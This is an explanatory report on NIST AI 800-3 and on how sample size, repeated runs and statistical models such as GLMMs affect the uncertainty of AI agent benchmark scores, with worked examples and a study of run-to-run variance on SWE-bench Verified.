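# NIST AI 800-3 and the Reporting of Sample Size, Repeated Runs and Uncertainty for AI Agent Benchmarks

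## What an agent benchmark score measures and what NIST AI 800-3 asks

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act over many steps, using tools to open files, run programs or search the web and responding to the results. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Companies, researchers and governments use benchmarks to compare agents, and they usually publish the result as one percentage. To interpret that percentage, a reader also needs to know how many tasks the benchmark contains, how many times the agent attempted each one, and whether the claim is about these particular tasks or about tasks like them. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published NIST AI 800-3, a research report on the statistics of benchmark scores.

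### From runs to a percentage

One common software engineering task for an agent is to fix a reported bug in an open-source program. The agent starts with the bug report and a copy of the code. The language model only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or money. A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For software tasks, the grader is usually a set of automated tests. Other benchmarks may compare the result with a known answer, or use a second language model or a person as the grader.

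A run is one attempt at one task, and a full pass is one run of every task. The grader records a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and the score is the average over all tasks, so 35 successes on 50 tasks give a score of 70%. Evaluators who run each task several times can average the results within each task and then across tasks, which gives every task the same weight. The usual symbols are n for the number of tasks and K for the number of runs per task.

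The score measures the whole agent, not just the language model. The same model can score differently with a different scaffold or a higher step limit. The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so an early difference in wording can lead to a different command, and after thirty commands two runs may have little in common. Slow servers and failed package installations add some randomness too.

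### How far chance can move a score

Suppose an agent passes 35 of 50 tasks, with one run each. Had the benchmark's makers picked 50 other tasks of the same sort, the count would probably have come out a little different, at 32, say, or 39. The standard error measures this wobble: it is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, due to chance. For pass-or-fail results with one run per task, it follows from the score p, written as a fraction, and the number of tasks:

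standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.065

The standard error is 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 57% to 83%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew 50 fresh tasks and computed a range this way, about 95% of their ranges would contain the agent's true success rate.

With 500 tasks and the same score, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the interval runs from about 66% to 74%. Ten times as many tasks make the interval only about three times narrower, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks, and each new agent task needs its own working environment and grader.

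On a 50-task benchmark, each task is worth 2 percentage points, so an agent that scores 76% has passed three more tasks than the agent at 70%. Its interval runs from about 64% to 88% and mostly overlaps with the interval for the agent at 70%. This overlap does not prove that the two agents are equal. Because both agents faced the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can detect smaller differences than comparing the two intervals, but the two percentages alone are not enough to do this.

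The simple formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. An agent that passes all 50 tasks gets a standard error of zero, as if its success rate were certain. Yet an agent that fails 6% of the time would pass all 50 in about one of every 22 runs. Statisticians have other intervals for such cases, and evaluators need them more often as agents' scores approach 100%.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

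The interval from 57% to 83% estimates the agent's generalized accuracy, which is the success rate to expect over the wider population of tasks like those in the benchmark. This is often what people want to know. A company choosing an agent to repair its own code, for example, wants to know how the agent will do on similar bugs, not just on the 50 in the benchmark. A developer checking whether last week's change improved the agent on a fixed test may care only about benchmark accuracy, which is the success rate the agent would have if it could run these same tasks an unlimited number of times.

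Two imaginary agents show why the difference matters. The steady agent always passes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of passing any task, whether or not it is in the benchmark. After one run of 50 tasks, both might have passed 35.

| Imaginary agent | Runs per task | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
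|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0 | 6.5 points |
| Steady | 10 | 0 | 6.5 points |
| Erratic | 1 | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Erratic | 10 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

The steady agent's results vary only from task to task, which statisticians call between-task variance. The evaluator can learn more about the wider population of tasks only by testing it on new ones. The erratic agent's results vary when it repeats the same task, which is within-task variance, and repeated runs average that out. Real agents presumably fall between the two, so running each of 50 tasks ten times gives less information about tasks in general than running 500 different tasks once each, though both yield 500 results.

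It takes a second full pass to tell the steady agent from the erratic one. The steady agent repeats its results exactly, while the erratic agent's result changes on about 21 of the 50 tasks. A user would also want to know which kind of agent they have, since the steady agent's failures are at least predictable.

The ordinary standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, which for single pass-or-fail runs is the same formula as above. NIST's *New Report*, the summary that the agency issued with NIST AI 800-3, explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who has only one run per task cannot tell how much too wide it is.

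News reports seldom include enough detail to work any of this out. In October 2026, for example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described a chemistry benchmark from the data company Scale AI and a center within NIST. The benchmark has 600 questions, and the best of roughly 30 models reached about 67% accuracy. The article gives neither the number of attempts per question nor an interval. If each model answered every question once and each answer was marked right or wrong, the interval for the top score would extend nearly 4 points either side. An agent benchmark with 50 tasks would have a much wider interval than this fairly large question benchmark.

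Intervals of this kind do not cover systematic error, which shifts every run the same way. If the grader accepts broken repairs, the score will be too high in every full pass, and more passes will only make the wrong score look more precise. The calculation also assumes, without testing, that the 50 tasks resemble the work a buyer has in mind.

### What NIST AI 800-3 asks of evaluators

Andrew Keller, Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, Ryan Steed, Anita Rao, Julia Sharp and Amanda Bergman wrote NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). They write that some common ways of computing benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty or rest on unnoticed assumptions. NIST's publication record is dated February 17, 2026, and the agency announced the report two days later.

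The report came from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The new name was in use by October 12, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described the center as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. The name fits a recent executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

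NIST argues that evaluations gain statistical validity when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model, an account of how chance enters the results, and disclose its assumptions. The interval from 57% to 83% already depends on such a model, which assumes that the 50 tasks are independent random draws from a large population and that the agent ran each task once, but most people who publish such an interval never state these assumptions.

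Readers can challenge an evaluator's assumptions only if the evaluator discloses them. Suppose the calculation treats the 50 tasks as independent, but 20 of them come from a single software project. An agent that can handle the project's unusual layout may pass nearly all 20, and one that cannot may fail nearly all of them. The 20 tasks therefore provide less information than 20 unrelated ones would, and the true uncertainty is larger than 6.5 points.

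NIST does not prescribe a single formula. In its view, evaluators have to choose a method that suits their goal and data, and should always define which accuracy the published number estimates. In the 50-task example, the evaluator could do this in a couple of sentences, saying that they treat the tasks as a random sample of bug reports from projects of a certain kind, ran each task once, and offer the interval as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

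### Legal status and numbering

NIST's summary of AI 800-3 sets no requirement. In it, NIST calls the document a report and a publication, and addresses it to people who want to understand and communicate AI performance better. Within a week, a trade press article, Jamison's (2026) *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, presented it as guidance. A separate draft, NIST AI 800-2, gives practical advice on running benchmarks and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offers that draft for voluntary adoption.

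A legislature or another agency could still make a research report binding by writing it into a law, a contract or a policy. No such step is known for 800-3 as of early December 2026. Federal contracts are one place such a requirement might appear, since the government has reason to ask how well the AI systems it buys work. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, put a new contract clause for language-model systems into effect on October 19, 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists duties concerning the protection of government data, human oversight and the reporting of security incidents, but none concerning benchmark statistics.

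The clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a contractor's model for bias, truthfulness and safety, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. A statistical standard could one day apply to those assessments, but FedScoop's account mentions none. The clause uses an appendix of a different NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, to identify the subcontractor activities it covers, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The closest link between CAISI and federal purchasing appears to be an agreement with GSA, which NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes. CAISI agreed to support the evaluation needs of USAi, a platform that helps agencies adopt AI, but this offer of technical support does not oblige vendors to report anything.

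NIST's news list still shows the February report as NIST AI 800-3, with no sign of a revision. The same list carries a November item about a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), numbered SP 2400-801, which NIST opened for public comment on November 24, 2026. That draft is about uplift, the help an AI system gives a person beyond what that person already knows. "SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI. SP 2400 appears to be a new series, since NIST's list of its Special Publication series stopped at SP 2300 in March 2025. Despite the "800" in its number, NIST AI 800-3 belongs to a series called Trustworthy and Responsible AI, not to NIST's Special Publication 800 series, which deals with computer security.

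### From questions to agents

The report's evidence comes from 22 language models that answered questions from three benchmarks, so applying it to agents means extending it. The basic arithmetic still applies, because a grader's pass or fail enters the formulas just as a right or wrong answer does. The assumptions need more careful checking. A question takes one reply, while an agent's run may take hours, so evaluators of agents have a reason to use fewer tasks and repetitions, and the choice of statistical method matters most when samples are small. Runs also may not be independent. If a server fails, every run that depends on it may fail too.

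Testing an agent also requires decisions that a question benchmark mostly avoids. The evaluator has to choose the scaffold, set limits on time and money, and decide whether a run that crashed through no fault of the agent counts as a failure or gets a second try. Each choice can change the score, and the standard error reflects none of them. NIST's request to disclose assumptions seems, if anything, more useful for agents than for the question benchmarks that prompted it.

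## NIST AI 800-3: 22 language models on three question benchmarks

For NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues put questions from three widely used benchmarks to 22 language models. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard is a varied collection of reasoning puzzles, and Global-MMLU Lite tests general knowledge in a range of languages. The researchers also analyzed simulated results. A real model's true success rate is unknown, but in a simulation they set it themselves, so they can check whether an interval contains the true rate as often as it should.

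In agent-benchmark terms, each question is a task and each answer is a run. The study compares three ways to estimate accuracy, with an interval, from the answers. The simple average is the ordinary score with its ordinary standard error. The method NIST calls regression-free also averages, but it uses several answers per question and matches the standard error to the kind of accuracy the evaluator wants. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) is a regression that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw.

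### Why each accuracy needs its own standard error

The observed score is the natural estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, so an evaluator would publish the same percentage for both. The standard errors differ because repeating the evaluation would mean reusing the same tasks for benchmark accuracy and drawing new ones for generalized accuracy.

Start with one task that the agent solves with probability p. The result of a single run, 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), and the average of K independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/K. Let W stand for the average of p(1 − p) across the tasks, which is the within-task variance. The score is the average of n task averages, so when the tasks stay the same,

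variance of the score = W/(nK)

For generalized accuracy, the luck of the draw in picking tasks matters as well. Let B stand for the between-task variance, which is the variance of the true success rates from one task to another. Averaging over n randomly drawn tasks divides it by n, so

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nK)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Both formulas are standard statistics that long predate NIST AI 800-3 and are not quoted from it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a language model's score in the same way. Much later work builds on this paper, which came from the AI company Anthropic.

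Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an agent solves half of them with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. Its average success rate is 0.6. Each task's rate differs from that average by 0.3, so B is 0.3², or 0.09. W is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error for generalized accuracy | Standard error for benchmark accuracy |
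|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.0 points | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points | 1.7 points |

Five runs per task cut the standard error for benchmark accuracy by more than half. The standard error for generalized accuracy falls much less and never drops below 3.0 points, because B/n does not depend on K. Running 267 tasks once each would make this standard error as low as running these 100 tasks an unlimited number of times.

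Treating the 500 results from 100 tasks as independent gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy. Miller warns against this. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites work by Zhou and colleagues on code benchmarks with repeated runs, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. Five runs per problem and a between-task variance three times the within-task variance would produce exactly those factors. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend the pooled formula shortly before they give a variance formula that contradicts it.

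The evaluator has to estimate B and W from the results. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate them separately, because the standard deviation of the n task averages, divided by √n, already contains both terms. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator takes each task's observed success rate q, computes q(1 − q)/(K − 1), averages this over the tasks and divides by n. The K − 1 corrects for the fact that results usually vary less over a few runs than over many. The formula needs at least two runs per task, since with one it divides by zero.

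With few runs per task, the choice of formula noticeably affects how often an interval covers the true value. The mathematics platform MathArena tested several intervals for benchmark accuracy by simulating 1,000 evaluations for each model and benchmark, with the questions fixed and four answers to each. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), nominal 95% intervals that plugged in each question's observed success rate covered the true value 87.75% of the time. The pooled interval came closest to the target, at 95.99%. Pooling can therefore be harmless for benchmark accuracy. The simulation did not test generalized accuracy, because the questions never changed.

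### How many runs are worth having

By Miller's rule, extra runs stop improving the estimate of generalized accuracy once W/K is small compared with B. If a model's true success rates across questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds.

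Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because this changes the model's behavior and may not reduce the total variance. Suppose the evenly spread success rates come from true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single word. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so success rates above one half become 1 and those below become 0. W falls to zero, but B triples to 1/4. The variance of a single pass is unchanged, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

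For agents, the balance between B and W varies considerably. The intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), is the share of the variance that lies between tasks, and it is 0.375 in the 100-task example. Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation with 64 runs per question on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions often require web search and other tools. With the older model GPT-5, it was about 0.75 to 0.77 on the two easier levels and 0.63 on the hardest. With the still older GPT-4o, it was 0.30 on the hardest level, which has only 26 questions. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, results varied more between repeated trials than between scenarios on all nine metrics, and the scenario accounted for 27% to 31% of the variance in task completion.

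These shares determine how much repeated runs help. If the share is 0.77, going from one run per task to five reduces the standard error for generalized accuracy by about 10%. If it is 0.30, the same step reduces it by about a third. In both cases, adding tasks reduces the error more for the same total number of runs, provided that more tasks exist. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when B is five times W, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Once an evaluator has used every task in the benchmark, repeated runs are the only way to reduce the variance further.

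### How a GLMM works

The formulas so far use only averages and make no assumption about the shape of the difficulty distribution. A GLMM adds such an assumption and extracts more information from the same data.

Adding percentage points can produce impossible success rates. If an agent solves a typical task 95% of the time, a task "ten points easier" would need a success rate of 105%. A GLMM avoids this by using log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 73% to 1, 90% to 2.2 and 99% to 4.6.

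The simplest GLMM for a benchmark is

log-odds of success = ability of the language model + effect of the task

Each language model has a single ability value. The task effect is positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones. The evaluator assumes that task effects are drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown standard deviation, called the task spread. Software then searches for the abilities and task spread that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It can also estimate each task's effect, pulling the estimate toward the average when the task has few results.

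The last step is to turn the log-odds back into a success rate. With an ability of 1 and a task spread of 1.5, the success rate on a task of average difficulty is about 73%. A task that is easier by one spread has log-odds of 2.5 and a success rate of 92%, a gain of 19 points. A task that is harder by the same amount has log-odds of −0.5 and a success rate of 38%, a loss of 35 points. Because the loss is larger than the gain, the average over the whole bell curve, called the generalized accuracy, is lower than 73%, at about 67%.

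A common approximation, which divides the log-odds by √(1 + 0.346 × spread²) before converting them, gives 68%. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2015) gives both methods. In its simulations of patients grouped by medical center, predictions that set every center's effect to zero instead of using either method were poorly calibrated, and the calibration was worse when the centers differed more.

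The gap can be larger for language models. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors by five models, found a spread of 2.8 between questions on the log-odds scale. With that spread and an ability of 1, the success rate on an average question is still 73%, but the average success rate across all questions is about 62%.

The US government's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro used item response theory, which is closely related to GLMMs. The UK AI Security Institute also has a statistical model closely related to GLMMs, for nested tasks and small samples.

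### What NIST found

On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar accuracy estimates but very different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average produced much wider intervals than the regression-free method because its standard error includes B. In the 100-task example with one run per task, including B gives a standard error of 4.9 points instead of the correct 3.9. The regression-free method leaves B out and also benefits from several answers per question.

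For generalized accuracy, the simple average again had the widest intervals. The regression-free intervals were narrower because extra answers shrink W/(nK), and the GLMM intervals were the narrowest. According to NIST, the GLMM's extra precision depends on additional assumptions. Part of the gain presumably comes from fitting all 22 language models together, since every model's answers help estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty.

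NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, there may be enough evidence that one model is better on these 198 questions, but not enough to tell which would be better on 198 new ones. The statement that model A "significantly outperforms" model B is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of accuracy.

The GLMM also estimated the difficulty of every GPQA-Diamond question. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions the models would get wrong. Questions labeled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" had nearly the same median difficulty for the models, although difficulty varied most among the undergraduate questions. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult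 for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

The most instructive result for agents comes from BIG-Bench Hard, which groups its questions by type. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the fallacies, the models' results on the penguin problems were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question but varied more from question to question.

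This trade-off is unavoidable for any single model because each result is either a pass or a fail. At an average of 83%, B and W must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so a larger B means a smaller W. To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, an evaluator would mostly need new problems for the penguin benchmark, while repeating the existing problems would help more for the fallacies. Some of the successes on the fallacies may also be lucky guesses, since there are only two possible answers, and this would add to the inconsistency.

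### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The two agents that scored 70% and 76% on the same 50 tasks have standard errors of 6.5 and 6.0 points. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 8.9 points, more than the 6-point gap. Miller recommends pairing the results instead. For each task, the evaluator subtracts one agent's result from the other's, which gives −1, 0 or 1. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n.

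For the same published percentages, the standard error now depends on which tasks each agent passed. It is 7.7 points if the better agent passed nine tasks that the other failed and failed six that the other passed. It is 3.4 points if the better agent passed every task the other passed and three more.

Even the second case is weak evidence. The agents' results differ on only three tasks, and if the agents were equally good, all three differences would favor the same agent one time in four. With so few differences, calculating this probability exactly is safer than using a standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which also uses only the tasks on which exactly one agent succeeded.

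Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. The variance of the difference between two models' scores falls by twice the covariance between their true success rates, divided by n. Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on two benchmarks and Galleon 2.5 points higher on a third, so a simple tally favors Dreadnought. In the paired analysis, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because it comes from 5,000 questions. One of Dreadnought's leads comes from 164 questions, and the other from 250 problems that appear in several languages.

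Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tried this out on more than 100,000 pairs of real models. One example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that score around 50%, the gap has to reach this size before it is statistically significant:

| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
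| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing cancels the difficulty that the two models share, and averaging repeated runs reduces the randomness of single answers. Neither helps much alone, because the other source of variance remains. Wang found that in paired comparisons, within-task variance usually exceeds between-task variance. Repeated runs therefore help much more when comparing two similar agents than when estimating the generalized accuracy of one. More runs still cannot replace more tasks, but the variance that they cannot remove is much smaller in a paired comparison.

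Wang's findings also give a rule of thumb for comparing two agents when only their scores are published. With one run per task, the standard error of the paired difference is usually about the same as the standard error of either score. For two agents near 70% on 500 tasks, that is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

Evaluators can also work backward, from the gap they want to detect to the number of tasks they need. Miller's formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, is

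n = 7.85 × (D + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂)/δ²

D is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two agents' true success rates. The subscripts mark the two agents. In one example, Miller sets D at 1/9, ignores within-task variance, and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. (Miller derives 1/9 from evenly spread success rates with a correlation of 0.5. Those inputs give 1/12 instead, and about 727 questions.) Few agent benchmarks are that large. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from 1 to 10 answers per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

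### Are benchmark tasks a random sample of anything?

Generalized accuracy assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from some population. This is false for GPQA-Diamond, whose 198 questions are described in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* as the most challenging in the larger GPQA collection. At best, they represent other questions that would have passed the same selection, not the questions a chemist has every day.

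GPQA-Diamond has also become a dated choice. The best model on the Artificial Analysis list, GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3% on it, and the third-place model scores one point, or two questions, lower. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the ceiling (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). NIST's statistical argument does not depend on the benchmark's difficulty, but a new evaluation on GPQA-Diamond would have few failures to analyze.

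Researchers disagree about how much this matters because they disagree about what to estimate. Wang considers benchmark accuracy inappropriate for most evaluations, since people care about the underlying ability and not about particular questions. Wang's exceptions include a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. Ye sees a larger role for benchmark accuracy, including reporting on a published benchmark and comparing two models on the same problems. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also treat the fixed set of questions as the whole population, and ask how few of them an evaluator needs to run.

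For most uses of agent benchmarks, generalized accuracy seems the more honest target, as long as the evaluator says what the population is and admits that treating the questions as a sample from it is an assumption. Few buyers care about the 198 questions themselves, and an evaluator who reports only benchmark accuracy leaves buyers to make the harder inference. Ye is right, though, that a claim about benchmark accuracy needs no imaginary population.

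The tasks must also be independent draws, which is easier to test. When questions come in groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the group rather than the question as the unit of sampling. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. Global-MMLU Lite also covers many languages, so its ordinary standard errors could be too small as well.

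Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the uncertainty of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that turns each template into many variants with different names and numbers. The score's standard deviation across draws of 100 problems was 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.24 points when all 100 came from only 10 templates. The ordinary intervals were about as wide in both cases, so the share that covered the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

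Tasks in agent benchmarks can also share a source. The 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software repositories. Across 129 public submissions, Qiu found that the repository typically accounts for only 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. Even a share this small can substantially increase the standard error when many tasks come from the same repository. A textbook formula from survey sampling multiplies the ordinary variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the share of variance the source accounts for. With about 42 tasks per repository and ρ at 0.034, the variance is 2.4 times as large and the standard error about 1.5 times. These figures apply to an evaluator who wants to generalize to other repositories. They are rough and probably too low, because a few repositories supply most of the tasks.

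Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's tests, intervals based on resampling whole repositories covered the true score only 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when all 40 came from one. With a single repository, the data contain no information about how repositories differ. Qiu addresses this by estimating ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark, and three to ten previous submissions were enough to plan for a typical new one.

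### What happens when the GLMM is misspecified

A GLMM needs the same sampling assumptions and adds one about the shape of the difficulty distribution. NIST conditions its favorable results on the GLMM being well specified. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, reviewed what happens when the assumed shape is wrong, mainly with medical data in mind. They concluded that, overall, most estimates barely change when an analyst assumes a bell curve and the true shape is quite different.

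The main exception is the intercept, the constant term in the regression, which can be badly wrong, as can any average outcome computed from it. In one earlier study that McCulloch and Neuhaus cite, the error reached 20% or more when the true distribution was lopsided. This matters for benchmarks because, in the simple GLMM above, the ability is an intercept and generalized accuracy is an average computed from it. Estimates of the differences between language models are more reliable. When several models answer the same questions, the choice of model varies within each question, and McCulloch and Neuhaus found that assuming the wrong shape has almost no influence on estimates of such effects. A GLMM should therefore be more trustworthy for ranking models than for estimating how often one of them will succeed.

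The assumed shape of the difficulty distribution could realistically be wrong. Ye observes that success rates on benchmark problems tend to be close to either 0 or 1. A benchmark with many trivial tasks and many impossible ones has a difficulty distribution with two peaks, which a single bell curve fits poorly.

The simple GLMM also assumes that a task's difficulty relative to other tasks is the same for every language model, but one model may be good at chemistry and poor at logic, and another the reverse. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) relaxes this assumption by adding a second random effect for each combination of question and model. Its regressions on three benchmarks each have 200 questions and 1,000 such combinations. This extra term is probably more important for agents with different tools than for plain language models, since a task that requires a web browser is disproportionately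 hard for an agent without one.

NIST counts as an advantage of GLMMs that their assumptions can be checked to some extent. Plotting the estimated task effects to see whether they form a bell curve works poorly as a check, because McCulloch and Neuhaus show that such plots tend to reproduce whatever shape the analyst assumed. The exact outlines in NIST's plots of question difficulty call for the same caution, although the assumption can distort them less with 22 models' answers to each question than it could with a handful of medical visits per patient.

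A simpler safeguard is to compute the plain average alongside the GLMM's estimate. The average doesn't depend on any assumption about how question difficulty is distributed, so a clear gap between the two would be a reason to distrust the GLMM. NIST found that the two were close on GPQA-Diamond.

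## SWE-bench Verified run ten times with the same agents

Estimating within-task variance requires running the same tasks more than once, but most researchers who test agents run each task only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, measured this variance in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran a set of agents on all 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times each, changing nothing between runs.

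The researchers used three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a much larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds. The first, nano-agent, is a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves, so none of the models could have trained on it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it in training. Each pair of model and scaffold ran at the model's recommended temperature and again at temperature 0. With ten passes each, the 12 configurations produced 120 full passes and 60,000 runs, in which the agents made 1.88 million tool calls.

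### How far an unchanged agent's score moved

The table gives the average score over ten passes, with the standard deviation from pass to pass in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7 points) | 16.4% (1.2 points) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4 points) | 22.3% (1.8 points) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0 points) | 20.4% (1.0 points) |
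| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5 points) | 19.2% (1.5 points) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1 points) | 63.8% (1.6 points) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5 points) | 35.4% (1.7 points) |

Each configuration's best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The range tends to widen with more passes, so the standard deviation is better for applying these results to other evaluations. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, which is consistent with the ranges here.

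With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about one time in three, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that when a paper runs each agent once and reports a rise from 31% to 33%, the agent may not have improved.

Individual task results vary far more between runs than the total score does. On fixed tasks, the variance of the score from one full pass is W/n, where W is the within-task variance and n is the number of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that W is about 0.11, half of the total variance of 0.23. On average, a share 2W of the tasks, or roughly 110 of the 500, would change result between two passes. About as many tasks go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so most of these changes cancel out and the score moves by only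 a point or two.

The choice of scaffold affected scores much more than chance did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a difference too large to come from random variation between passes. A single pass is enough to detect a difference of that size, but not the 2- or 3-point improvements that research papers often report.

### Why temperature 0 did not make the runs identical

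Even at temperature 0, where a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or a piece of one), the same prompt can produce different text. Computers round the result of every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order depends on the hardware, how the software divides the work among processors, and which other requests the server is handling at the same time. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks.

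Temperature 0 brought no visible reduction in the standard deviation. It was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairs and the same in the other two. This doesn't establish that temperature 0 increases variation, because a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter, and none of the four increases would be statistically significant on its own.

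Lowering the temperature cost DeepSWE-preview 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 scored about the same as before. This supports Miller's advice not to lower the temperature to get steadier results. An evaluator who had done so with DeepSWE-preview would have measured a much weaker agent without reducing the noise.

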